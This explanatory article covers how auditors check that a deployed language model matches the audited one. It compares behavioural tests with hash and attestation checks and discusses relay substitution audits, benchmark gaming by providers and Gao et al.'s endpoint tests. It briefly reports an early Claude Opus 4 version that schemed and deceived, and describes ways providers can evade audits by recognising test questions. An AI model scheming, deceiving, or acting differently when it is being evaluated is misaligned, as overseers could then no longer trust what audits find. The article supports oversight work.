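# Checking that a deployed AI model is the one that was audited: tests of behaviour and tests of identity

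## The question, and the two ways to answer it

An audit of an AI model is an examination by someone outside the company that built it. Brundage et al. (2026) define such auditing as "rigorous third-party verification" of leading developers' safety and security claims, plus an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. An auditor's findings apply to the version of the model she examined. A large language model is mostly a file of numbers, the *weights*, which the developer sets by training and a computer uses to turn a user's text into a reply. The company can replace or edit this file at any time, and may keep the same product name.

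Suppose an auditor tests a model in March and finds that it refuses dangerous requests. In June she wants to know whether users still get that model. She can test whether the model they reach behaves like the one she audited, or she can look for evidence that it is the same model, such as a name, a fingerprint of the file or a mathematical proof.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 whole numbers, half of them prime, was prime. The March version was right 84.0% of the time and the June version 51.1%. The replies suggest that the model had changed how it answered rather than lost mathematical ability. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the March version gave in replies averaging 638 characters. The June version mostly gave a bare answer of about four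 characters. Its answer was "not prime" 98.7% of the time, which scores about 50% when half the numbers are prime. OpenAI offered both versions at the same time as dated snapshots, so anyone could compare them.

A later case had no dates to go by. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested a model that OpenAI offered under the name gpt-5-chat-latest. In early October 2025 they ran fourteen long conversations in which a second AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and compared the results with a mid-August run of the same fourteen opening prompts. In August, bad behaviours such as flattery and playing along with a delusion outweighed good ones such as pushback by about ten to one. In October, the good behaviours outweighed the bad by a ratio of the same order. Results for the older GPT-4o hardly changed between the two runs, so a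 change in the test itself is an unlikely explanation. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, though, and "latest" implies that OpenAI may switch the name to a newer model.

### Audited model, served model, deployed system

The *audited model* is the exact version that the auditor tested. The *served model* is the model that answers users' requests. The *deployed system* is the served model plus everything else that shapes its replies, such as the hidden instructions placed before each conversation (the *system prompt*), filters, tools, and any routing of requests between models. The *provider* is the company that runs the deployed system, and it may or may not be the model's developer. An *endpoint* is the network address to which other programs send requests for one model advertised by one provider.

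Tests of GPT-4o by Kirgis and colleagues illustrate the difference between a served model and a deployed system. They tested it on the ChatGPT website and through an endpoint that, according to OpenAI's documentation, exists for evaluating the model behind the website. Bad behaviours were nearly twice as intense through the endpoint, and the chatbot referred the user to outside help 40 times as often on the website. The researchers assumed that the two share the same weights, in which case all of that difference comes from what surrounds the model. But the conversations are also consistent with different weights, in which case some of the difference comes from the model itself.

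A provider can change many settings without changing the weights. *CertClaim* (2026), which proposes an audit method for AI coding services, lists the sampling settings (how much randomness goes into the choice of each word), the reasoning mode, the system prompts and the numerical format. vLLM, an open-source program for running models as a service, lets an operator set most of these when starting the server. Another startup option sets which revision of the model to load, and an operator who leaves it blank gets the default version. If the developer has changed the default since March, a routine restart in June can load different weights even though nobody intended a change.

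*Model substitution* means answering requests with a model other than the declared one, on purpose or by mistake. *Partial substitution* means doing so for only a fraction of requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) write in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider may substitute a smaller model because it costs less to run. They also mention a more innocent motive, which is that a provider may send some requests to a variant with spare capacity when the requested model is overloaded.

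### Structural and nominal typing

A similar question about sameness arises in programming languages. A *type* specifies what kind of value a variable may hold, and a *type checker* rejects programs that put the wrong kind of value in it. The checker can compare two types by name (*nominal* typing) or by structure (*structural* typing), as explained in *Nominal & Structural Typing* from Flow, a type checker for JavaScript.

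```
class Length { int amount; }    // in centimetres
class Time   { int amount; }    // in seconds

Length shelf = new Time();      // structural checker: accepts
                                // nominal checker: error
```

Suppose two classes, Time and Length, each hold one integer called "amount". A structural checker compares only their contents, so it accepts a Time where the program requires a Length. A nominal checker rejects the Time because it is a different type. The example comes from *The Case Against Structural Subtyping ... ?* (2011), a blog post in which the designer of a structurally typed language considers other people's objections to structural subtyping. His earlier post, *Why not use Structural Subtyping?*, argues that it lets programmers pass their own data to someone else's library as long as the data has the right fields, even if the library's author never heard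 of their types.

A *behavioural check* applies the structural approach to models. It compares the served model's outputs with those expected of the audited model, and passes the provider if they fit. An *identity check* applies the nominal approach, comparing a name, hash, signature or proof with the one on record for the audited model. Each check also has the weakness of its approach. A behavioural check will pass a different model that gives the same answers, just as the structural checker passes a Time. An identity check will flag a harmless copy whose fingerprint differs.

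Which of these counts as a mistake depends on what the provider promised, so the choice of measure should too. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a comparison of audit methods, recommends a coarse measure of writing style for checking which model is being served. It recommends a finer measure, based on the probabilities the model assigns to each word, only when the contract covers the exact configuration.

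### Where the analogy breaks

A type checker reads the whole declaration of Length, so it can confirm that the type has one field and no others. An auditor sees only a sample of a model's outputs, perhaps a few thousand replies to prompts from a range far too large to list, and each reply is partly random. Her position is closer to what programmers call *duck typing*, where a running program checks only the parts of an object that it uses.

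Structural type systems also accept a type that has more than the required fields. In an example from *Nominal And Structural Typing*, in the manual for N4JS, a language related to JavaScript, a Product with a name and a price passes as a Person because a Person needs only a name. Programmers find this convenient, but the equivalent is close to the worst case for an auditor, because the deployed model could do everything the audited one did on her questions and something else on other people's.

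The only structure she can read in full is the format of the requests an endpoint accepts and the replies it sends, and this is almost no evidence of which model is running. vLLM imitates the format of OpenAI's service, so software written for one works with the other whatever the model. It also has an option, meant mainly for measuring performance, that fills the model with random numbers instead of trained weights. If a provider used this option and entered the audited model's name, the endpoint would accept every valid request and return gibberish in the right format under the right name.

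The analogy to nominal typing also makes a provider's declaration that it serves a certain model seem more reliable than it is, because no compiler checks that declaration. In a nominal language, the compiler checks declarations against structure. If a class declares that it implements an interface but lacks a required function, the program does not compile. The N4JS manual accordingly describes nominal typing as structural typing plus an explicitly declared relation.

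### Three strengths of identity claim

Of all identity claims, a *declared name* establishes the least. In vLLM, the operator can type in any name, and the server copies it into the "model" field of every reply. Asking the model is no better. Cai and colleagues put the sentence "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI" in front of conversations with three models from other companies. The models' answers about their identity became much less accurate, though they occasionally contradicted the instruction and named their real developers. Even without that prompt, the models they tested could at best name their family and developer, and they answered questions about their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time.

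A *hash of the file* is much stronger. A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short string, which is 64 characters long in the common SHA-256 form. Changing any bit of the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that produces the same string. An auditor who recorded the *weights hash* in March can hash a file in June and know whether the two files match.

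A hash is a name that nobody chooses, because it is computed from the content it identifies. The programming language Unison identifies code by hash, and Unison's *The big idea* explains that ordinary names are metadata stored separately, with no effect on the hash. Unison's *Unique types* gives the example of Optional and Maybe, which the language treats as one type because they differ only in name. In its other example, the same rule makes a type for the four card suits identical to a type for the four compass directions. This is unwelcome, so Unison lets the programmer mark a type as unique, which mixes a freshly generated identifier into its hash. A weights hash also derives from content, and the auditor can compare two hashes as strings, as with names, without running anything. It is stricter than Unison's hash because it covers the bytes of the file and not their meaning, so the same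 weights saved in another file format give a different hash.

A matching file hash shows that a certain file exists. If the provider only reports the hash, it shows less, because anyone who has read the audit can copy it. A *digital signature* helps a little. Only the holder of a secret key can produce one, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, so it shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, though the statement can still be false. A *commitment* is a published value that binds the provider to one set of weights without revealing them, which matters when the weights are a trade secret. The provider cannot later claim that it meant different weights. But even if an auditor hashes the file on the provider's own disk, that does not show that the server loaded that file.

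In the strongest claim, a *hash is bound to the computation* that produced a particular reply. One way to do this is *attestation*, in which the machine's hardware signs a statement of which code and data the machine loaded. These are usually loaded into a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine. A second way is to rerun requests on a *reference copy*, a trusted copy of the audited model that the auditor can run herself. A third is a cryptographic proof, a piece of data that the provider could not feasibly have produced with other weights. All three still require some trust. With attestation, as Cai and colleagues point out, the auditor relies on the hardware manufacturer's product instead of the provider's honesty. The binding also covers only what went into the hash, and a hash of the weights leaves out the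 system prompt.

### When weights and behaviour come apart

| | Same behaviour | Different behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Same weights** | The provider runs the audited file with the audited settings. | The provider runs the audited file and adds a system prompt telling the model to agree with users. |
| **Different weights** | The provider runs a compressed copy whose answers the auditor cannot tell from the original's. | The provider answers with a smaller, cheaper model under the same name. |

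A behavioural check should flag the cases in the right-hand column, and an identity check on the weights should flag those in the bottom row. Only the behavioural check should flag the added system prompt, and only the identity check should flag the compressed copy.

The compression here is *quantization*, storing or running a model's numbers at lower precision. Going from 16 bits per number to 8 halves the memory the weights need. Cai and colleagues compared several models with their 8-bit copies. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 scored 78.2% and its copy 77.8%, and on a set of very hard science questions the copy did better than the original. They also trained classifiers to distinguish the originals' text from the copies', but these did no better than chance. Smaller models can lose more accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3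 scored 20.4% on a mathematics benchmark, and its copy scored 15.2%. So the compressed copy belongs in the "same behaviour" cell for some models and some questions, and an auditor does not know in advance which.

A finding of "same behaviour" applies only to the questions asked and the settings used. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small open model (trained it further on a modest set of examples) on medical advice, and varied the share of the advice that was subtly harmful. The model can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers to his alignment questions looked no different from those of a copy trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the share rose. An auditor who tested only the default setting,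 with reasoning on, would have passed a model that had changed a good deal, and a provider that later turned reasoning down to save money would have exposed the change. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately and in small models, so his result shows that this can happen, but not how often.

The main argument for identity checks is that if the weights are the same, everything the auditor learned about them in March still holds in June, including results she has no time to reproduce. Properties that nobody has thought to test are also unchanged. A behavioural check confirms only the results it retests. The argument for behavioural checks is that users interact with the whole deployed system, which can behave differently with the same weights if, for example, it has a new system prompt.

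### False alarms, power and the number of queries

Since replies vary even when nothing has changed, a behavioural check is a statistical test. Cai and colleagues write it in the standard form. Let $P(y|x)$ be the probability that a model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The *null hypothesis*, the assumption that the test tries to overturn, is that the provider is honest:

$$P_{actual}(y|x) = P_{spec}(y|x) \text{ for all prompts } x$$

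Here "spec" stands for the model the provider specified. The alternative hypothesis is that the deployed model and the spec behave differently on some prompts. The test's *false-alarm rate* is how often it flags an honest provider, and its *power* is how often it flags one that has substituted another model. Auditors commonly fix the false-alarm rate in advance, often at 5%, and then gather enough replies to get decent power. They flag the provider when the *p-value*, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the provider is honest, falls below the chosen false-alarm rate.

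The null hypothesis, taken literally, is false for almost every provider. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, with randomness switched off, and the outputs never matched exactly. They attribute this to differences in software and to the way graphics chips do arithmetic. An auditor therefore has to allow some difference, and it is hard to decide how much. *CertClaim* argues that existing methods either accuse honest providers whose setup has changed in permitted ways or miss models derived from the claimed one, and that a wider tolerance does not fix both problems. Kaplan's precaution is a *null test*, which compares two batches of replies from the same unchanged model to measure how much difference comes from noise alone.

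How many queries does an auditor need? Suppose the served model differs from the audited one on a fraction $r$ of requests, and she sends $n$ requests chosen at random. Each one misses the difference with probability $1-r$. If the requests are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that all of them miss is

$$(1-r)^n$$

For a 95% chance of seeing the difference, the chance of missing it in all $n$ queries must be 5% or less, so $n$ must be at least $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-r)$. That is 29 queries when $r$ is 10%, 299 when it is 1%, and 2,995 when it is 0.1%. A good rule of thumb is $3/r$.

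The same reasoning underlies spot checks on data held by untrusted storage companies. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues calculate that if a server has corrupted 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks, checking 460 random blocks will detect the corruption with a probability above 99%. They also state that spot checks cannot find a single corrupted byte, so they propose storing the file with enough redundancy to repair small damage. An auditor of a language model has no comparable remedy.

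The formula gives a minimum number of queries, because an auditor may receive a substituted reply without recognising it. In one simulation, Cai and colleagues mixed replies from an 8-bit copy of a large Llama model into genuine ones. When a fifth of the replies come from the copy, 14 queries give a 95% chance of receiving at least one of them. Yet their test, which compared the two sets of text piece by piece, detected the substitution only about 5% of the time. This was the same as its false-alarm rate, so the result was uninformative. If the auditor recognises a substituted reply only with probability $d$, then $r$ in the formula becomes $rd$. With $r$ at 10% and $d$ at 20%, the number of queries needed rises from 29 to 149.

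False alarms accumulate by the same arithmetic. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, running it on 299 honest replies gives a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. A single flagged reply therefore proves nothing, and the auditor has to compare the number of flags with the number honest serving would produce.

All of this assumes that the auditor's requests are a fair sample of everyone's. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises well-known test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. For an auditor who asks only those questions, $r$ is zero, and she will miss the substitution however many she asks.

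## One name, more than one model: Llama 4 Maverick, o3 and rerouted requests

### The Maverick on the leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, as files that anyone could download. Maverick is the larger, with 400 billion parameters according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes on the series. Meta's launch text, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied to his blog, credited Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena. LMArena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. The votes produce chess-style ratings, and 1417 was enough for second place. But Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not among the released files.

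After users began asking about this, LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. Its statement of 8 April, also on Willison's blog, said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) noted that the experimental version's replies were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. LMArena then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and includes a user's post that put it in 32nd place. LMArena also tightened its leaderboard policies and decided to score only the unmodified Maverick from then on.

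Meta had not broken an explicit rule. The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not forbid customised models, and that Meta had entered this one under the accurate name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". But there was no notice that the results did not apply to the model people could download.

The downloadable version appeared on the leaderboard as "Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct". Anyone comparing the exact names would have seen the difference on the first day, but people shortened both to "Maverick". Comparing names works only if the developer gives each new version a new name, which it doesn't have to do. LMArena could resolve the confusion because Meta had published the weights of one version, so LMArena could run it independently. It could not have done this with a model that only its developer can run.

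### The o3 that ARC Prize tested

OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in December 2024. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI models on visual puzzles most people find easy, tested it for the announcement. The model solved 75.7% of the puzzles within the foundation's spending limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. The o3 that customers could use solved 41% on the low reasoning setting and 53% on medium when ARC Prize tested it.

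OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every version on sale used less compute than the one tested in December. OpenAI had also trained the December model, but not the released one, on ARC Prize's public practice puzzles. Some of the drop therefore comes from the different weights and some from the reduced compute, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed.

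The research institute Epoch AI found a similar gap for OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had announced a score above 25% in December, but Epoch measured about 10% for the released model. This is weaker evidence that the model changed, because OpenAI ran the December test itself and, as Epoch noted, might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems.

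Like ARC Prize, outside evaluators often test a different version of a model from the one that is released. A developer that wants to publish their results on launch day has to give them access some weeks earlier, when it may still be training the model, and the released version can be better or worse than the one they tested. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version and said that it had largely fixed the problem. Apollo's finding was about the early version, so it couldn't show whether the released one had the same problem.

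An auditor's findings may therefore be out of date on the day the model is released to the public. ARC Prize's remedy was to test again after release, which is sound but doubles the work. If the auditor recorded a hash of the weights she tested, she can ask for the hash of the released file, and a match would spare her the second round. A mismatch would show only that something had changed, which she should expect after several more weeks of training.

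### Rerouting that the provider discloses

Sometimes the provider says openly that another model may answer. 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Taiwanese article that draws on the technology site MarkTechPost, reports that Anthropic screens each request to Claude Fable 5 for sensitive content. When the screen finds some, the system passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. If a program made the request, the response object (the package of data around the reply) names the model that actually ran.

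This is far better than what visitors to LMArena got, because a customer can count how many of her requests went to Opus 4.8. But rerouting still complicates an audit. Suppose the auditor sends a thousand dangerous requests to Fable 5 and gets a thousand refusals. If the screen caught them all, she has tested the screen and Opus 4.8, and has learned nothing about how Fable 5 would respond to a dangerous request that the screen missed. To learn that, she needs access to Fable 5 with the screen switched off. A random sample of ordinary requests would test Fable 5 but tell her little about the screen, since few or none of them would set it off.

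Even if a label is true, the auditor cannot confirm that from the label alone, because it is only a name the provider declares. An honest provider's label can also be wrong if an engineer updates the routing and forgets to update the label. And "Opus 4.8" is a product name, which does not specify which weights file ran or at what precision. The auditor can treat the label as a claim to test, and use it to choose which reference copy to compare the reply with.

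A provider can also disclose this kind of change in a setting that few users look at. According to 商傳媒, the model marketplace OpenRouter offers cheaper service from quantized weights, and the option is on by default. The same article describes a router from Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, that picks a model for each query by its context, complexity and subject. Early users reportedly saved 30% to 50%, so there is a good commercial reason to expect more routing of this kind.

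### Asking the model what it is

The label is only the provider's word, and asking the model itself reveals its family and developer at best. Cai and colleagues put questions such as "Who are you?" 500 times each to four open models and to 8-bit copies of them, and searched the replies for the names of the model family and developer. When they asked directly about size or precision, the models often refused to answer or made up a number.

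A model cannot inspect its own file, so it can report its name only if the name was in its training data or is in the conversation, for instance in the system prompt. Quantization happens after training, so an 8-bit copy gives the same answers about itself as the original. A system prompt can supply a false name, as in the Llama experiment described earlier. The provider can also send the standard identity questions to the genuine model, as it can with any well-known test question.

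Identity questions can still reveal that a provider has swapped in another company's model, if it has done nothing to hide the swap. They can't detect the more likely substitution of a smaller or compressed model from the same family.

### Relays that pass on a name

The problem is worst when the company selling access does not run the model itself. A *relay* forwards a customer's request to a service it chooses and returns the reply. Customers use relays because they are cheaper, because one account covers many developers' models, or because the developer does not sell in their country. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 relays offering access where the developer does not sell, used in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. If one of those relays served a different model from the one requested, the papers that used it attribute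 their results to the wrong model.

The model names that relays return are almost no help in checking which model answered. For *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 relays. The returned names mostly matched the request, even at relays whose answers were much worse than the official ones. One relay returned a dated version name for Astra in 101 of 185 replies and an undated name in the rest.

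Auditors therefore have to look at the replies, and four teams did so in 2026, each in a different way.

- Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap, a tool that sends an endpoint a set of questions and finds the known model whose replies are most similar.
- Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, made each model list its reasoning steps in a fixed format. They then trained classifiers on features such as the number of steps, their length and whether the answer was right.
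- Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, asked about obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where it gives the same answer every time but other models give different ones. A wrong answer works as well as a right one, because the test compares the relay with the genuine model and not with the truth.
- Wu and colleagues chose 25 questions per model that the genuine model gets right and cheaper models tend to get wrong, and asked each one five times.

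| Audit | Sample | Result | Same test on the genuine model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at 3 relays | 11 endpoints matched a model other than the advertised one | 3% false alarms |
| Lin and colleagues | 10 relays, 275 replies per model | Between 13% and 97% of "GPT-5" replies looked like GPT-5, depending on the relay | 97% looked like GPT-5 |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 endpoints at 6 relays | 7 endpoints failed, 2 of them narrowly | 0 failures in 16 tests |
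| Wu and colleagues | 20 relays, 36 endpoints | 9 relays failed for at least one model | 0 failures in 1,000 simulations per model |

The decision rule that Fang and colleagues use is simple enough to give in full. They first ask the genuine model the same questions again and count how often it disagrees with its own recorded answers. From this they compute $p_0$, a cautious upper limit on its rate of self-disagreement. If a relay then disagrees with the recorded answers on $k$ of $n$ questions, the p-value is

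$$\Pr(X \ge k), \quad X \sim \text{Binomial}(n, p_0)$$

and the relay fails if this is below 5%. The genuine Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with itself on 4.3% of the questions. At one relay the figure was 47.9%, which is far too large to be noise.

Six of the seven endpoints that failed this audit claimed to serve Claude models, which were also the most expensive in the test. However, the team collected the reference answers through OpenRouter, with the choice of provider fixed, so those answers also depend on an intermediary sending requests to the right place.

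### What a failed test means

A relay can fail these tests even with the right model behind it, so the table is not a count of fake models. In the audit by Wu and colleagues, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) than the official service did for identical requests. A long hidden system prompt would produce such a surplus, but so would false accounting. All five relays failed the accuracy test in both rounds. Hidden instructions can change a score a great deal. In an early pilot, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 when the researchers removed an explicit instruction about refusing.

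The claims about which model replaced which are even less reliable. For two relays, LLMmap matched "GPT-5" to GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Yet on a set of competition mathematics problems, these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a swap should cause a much larger drop. LLMmap has to return the nearest model in its database, so a wrong match is the more likely explanation. In four of the 11 mismatches, the nearest model was a larger or newer one from the same family, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini, and a relay trying to save money has little reason to make that swap. The mismatched endpoints did differ from the official ones in some way, but 11 out of 24 is probably too high an estimate of substitution.

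Passing a test is not conclusive either. Wu and colleagues mixed genuine Astra replies with replies from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family. Their test flagged the mixture in only 4% of simulations when a quarter of the replies came from Luna, and in 78% when half did. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, all three relays passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash but answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the relays served the real model with its reasoning turned down, which would not change its weights.

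Paying more seems to help somewhat. In the cleanest comparison, Fang and colleagues tested seven relays that each sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheap version failed at five of the seven and the expensive version at one. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern, with failures at seven of ten cheap relays and two of ten others, though with so few relays the difference could be chance (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and lost accuracy, but with only three relays they were unlikely to find one. None of the teams sampled relays at random, so their failure rates cannot be generalized to the whole market.

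The results also go out of date quickly. When Wu and colleagues repeated their test on 35 endpoints 11 to 18 days later, five that had failed now passed and two that had passed now failed. Most of the five had been borderline, but one of the two new failures was not borderline. A relay that charged the official price for Astra had matched the official service in the first round but fell about 25 percentage points behind it in the second. When asked about the February 2026 Super Bowl, it sometimes replied that the game had not yet taken place and sometimes answered correctly. This mix would be expected if the relay had begun sending some of its traffic to an older model.

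## Thirty-one Llama endpoints tested by their output

The relay audits mostly covered closed models, so their standard had to be the developer's service. If a developer has published the weights, an auditor can download them and run a reference copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) did this for four of Meta's Llama models in *Model Equality Testing*. In July and August 2024 they collected replies from 31 commercial endpoints at nine companies, and found that 11 had a distribution of replies that differed from that of Meta's weights. Earlier outside checks mostly tracked endpoints' scores on multiple-choice or short-answer benchmarks. Gao and colleagues instead compared whole distributions of replies, using a statistical test with a controlled false-alarm rate. Later auditors still compare their methods with this test.

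### Comparing two batches of replies

Let $P$ be the distribution of replies from the reference copy and $Q$ the distribution from the endpoint, for the same prompts and sampling settings. The test decides between two hypotheses:

$$H_0: P = Q \qquad\qquad H_1: P \neq Q$$

The number of possible replies makes this hard. Llama 3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,256, so two replies of 50 tokens will rarely be identical even if they come from the same model. The auditor needs a way to give credit for partial resemblance. A *kernel* is a function $k$ that takes two replies and returns a number for how alike they are. Gao and colleagues use the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two replies have the same token:

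$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length of a reply, and the term in the sum is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if they don't. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) then compares the two sides:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\;y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

The first term is the average similarity of two reference replies to the same prompt, and the second is the same average for two endpoint replies. The third term subtracts twice the average similarity of mixed pairs, each with one reference reply and one endpoint reply. If the two distributions are the same, mixed pairs are as similar on average as the other pairs, and the result is zero.

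Suppose the prompt is "The cat slept" and the auditor collects three replies from each side, counting each word as a token.

| Reference copy | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| on the mat | on the mat |
| on the sofa | by the fire |
| on a chair | by the door |

The three pairs of reference replies match in 2, 1 and 1 positions, an average of 4/3. The endpoint's three pairs also average 4/3. The nine mixed pairs have 10 matches in total, an average of 10/9. The MMD is therefore 4/3 + 4/3 − 2 × 10/9 = 4/9, or about 0.44.

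To find out whether 0.44 is large, the auditor can pool all six replies and split them into two groups of three in each of the ten possible ways. Four of these splits, including the real one, give an MMD of 0.44 or more, so the p-value is 40% and she has no evidence against the endpoint. Three replies a side can never be enough, because the real split is always one of the ten and the p-value therefore can't fall below 10%, even if the two sides have no words in common.

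The Hamming kernel uses only how often each token occurs at each position, so it can miss changes in which tokens occur together. Suppose the reference copy answers "red wine" or "white bread" equally often, and the endpoint answers "red bread" or "white wine" equally often. The MMD is zero, although the two never give the same answer. Other kernels avoid this, but one that counts only identical replies finds almost no matches in a small sample, and one that compares all substrings is slow. In simulations, the Hamming kernel needed the fewest replies to detect most changes.

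### What the test can detect

For the simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages. They cut off each reply at 50 tokens and took about ten replies per prompt, or 250 from each side. With the false-alarm rate at 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized copies and against copies with a watermark (a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text later). But the power depended heavily on the model:

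| Model | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy | Watermark | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% | 6% |

The test flagged the 8-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B no more often than the original. An auditor therefore has to measure the test's power on her particular model before drawing any conclusion from a pass.

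The test was also weak at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, and it improved only slowly with more replies. This weakness matters less in practice, because 16-bit precision is commonly accepted and few people would call its use a substitution.

The results for fine-tuning are more encouraging. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B further on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or computer code. The test detected the change more than half the time after one pass through the examples, even for the version trained on code, although all the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The training also changed replies on other subjects, so an auditor may not need to guess what a provider fine-tuned a model for. This result comes from one small model, though, and the test does not show whether the change did any harm.

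The test detected every swap between a Llama model and a model from another family. The researchers had to match characters instead of tokens to compare models that divide text into tokens differently, which lowers the test's power. Under these conditions, when an endpoint advertised Llama 3.1 70B but served the 8B version, the test detected the swap only 53% of the time. A provider trying to save money would be most likely to make this swap. Collecting five times as many replies raised the power against an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B from 30% to 96%.

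### The eleven flagged endpoints

Gao and colleagues made their tests of the live endpoints lenient towards the providers. They compared each endpoint with both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights, and counted a rejection only if the endpoint differed from both. They lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%, repeated the test on ten batches of replies, and flagged an endpoint only if at least half of the tests rejected it. They tested the 8B models on coding problems and chat questions as well as Wikipedia. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

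The test flagged all four of Amazon's endpoints, all four of Perplexity's, two of Groq's and one of Fireworks'. All the endpoints from Anyscale, Azure, Deepinfra, Replicate and Together passed. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication. The team published its code and about a million replies so others can check the work.

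Because the rules were cautious, a pass is weak evidence that an endpoint served Meta's weights. When the researchers applied the same rules to their own 8-bit copies, they detected the copy of Llama 3 8B 0% of the time and that of Llama 3.1 8B 12% of the time, but both 70B copies more than 90% of the time. Ten of the 20 endpoints that passed served 8B models, and any of these could have been running at 8 bits. Together's endpoints passed even though the company had disclosed that it used quantization. Replicate's Llama 3 70B passed with a rejection rate of 48%, just under the cut-off, while the genuine weights had a rate of 0%. So more than the 11 endpoints that failed probably differed from Meta's weights that summer.

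### Further away than another model

Because the MMD measures a distance, Gao and colleagues could also measure how far each endpoint was from the reference copy. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was 0.03 from the reference. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, was also 0.03 from Llama 3 8B, and two other small models were 0.04 from it. Some other endpoints were further from the reference than a different model would have been.

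The distance alone does not show that Perplexity was serving another model, because the MMD also rises when an endpoint gives less varied replies. In the toy example, an endpoint that answered "on the mat" every time would score 0.33, even though the reference copy gives that answer too. Perplexity's replies did vary less. Asked to continue a passage about a book of film interviews, its endpoint gave St. Martin's Press, 1988, in all three samples printed in the paper, while the reference copy's answers varied. A lower *temperature*, the setting for how much randomness goes into each word, makes replies less varied without any change to the weights. The test detects a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1 nearly every time.

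But temperature is probably not the whole explanation. Perplexity's Llama 3.1 8B solved 6% of the coding problems, compared with 67% for the 32-bit reference copy. Less randomness does not usually make a model so much worse at coding. A hidden instruction, a software fault or different weights could have caused the gap, and the replies are not enough to tell which.

The other flagged endpoints for the same model scored very differently on these problems. Groq's solved 26%, Amazon's 52% and Fireworks' 68%, which is as good as the reference. A flag therefore shows that an endpoint's replies come from a different distribution than the reference's, which may or may not be worse for the user.

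### The challenge from Cai and colleagues

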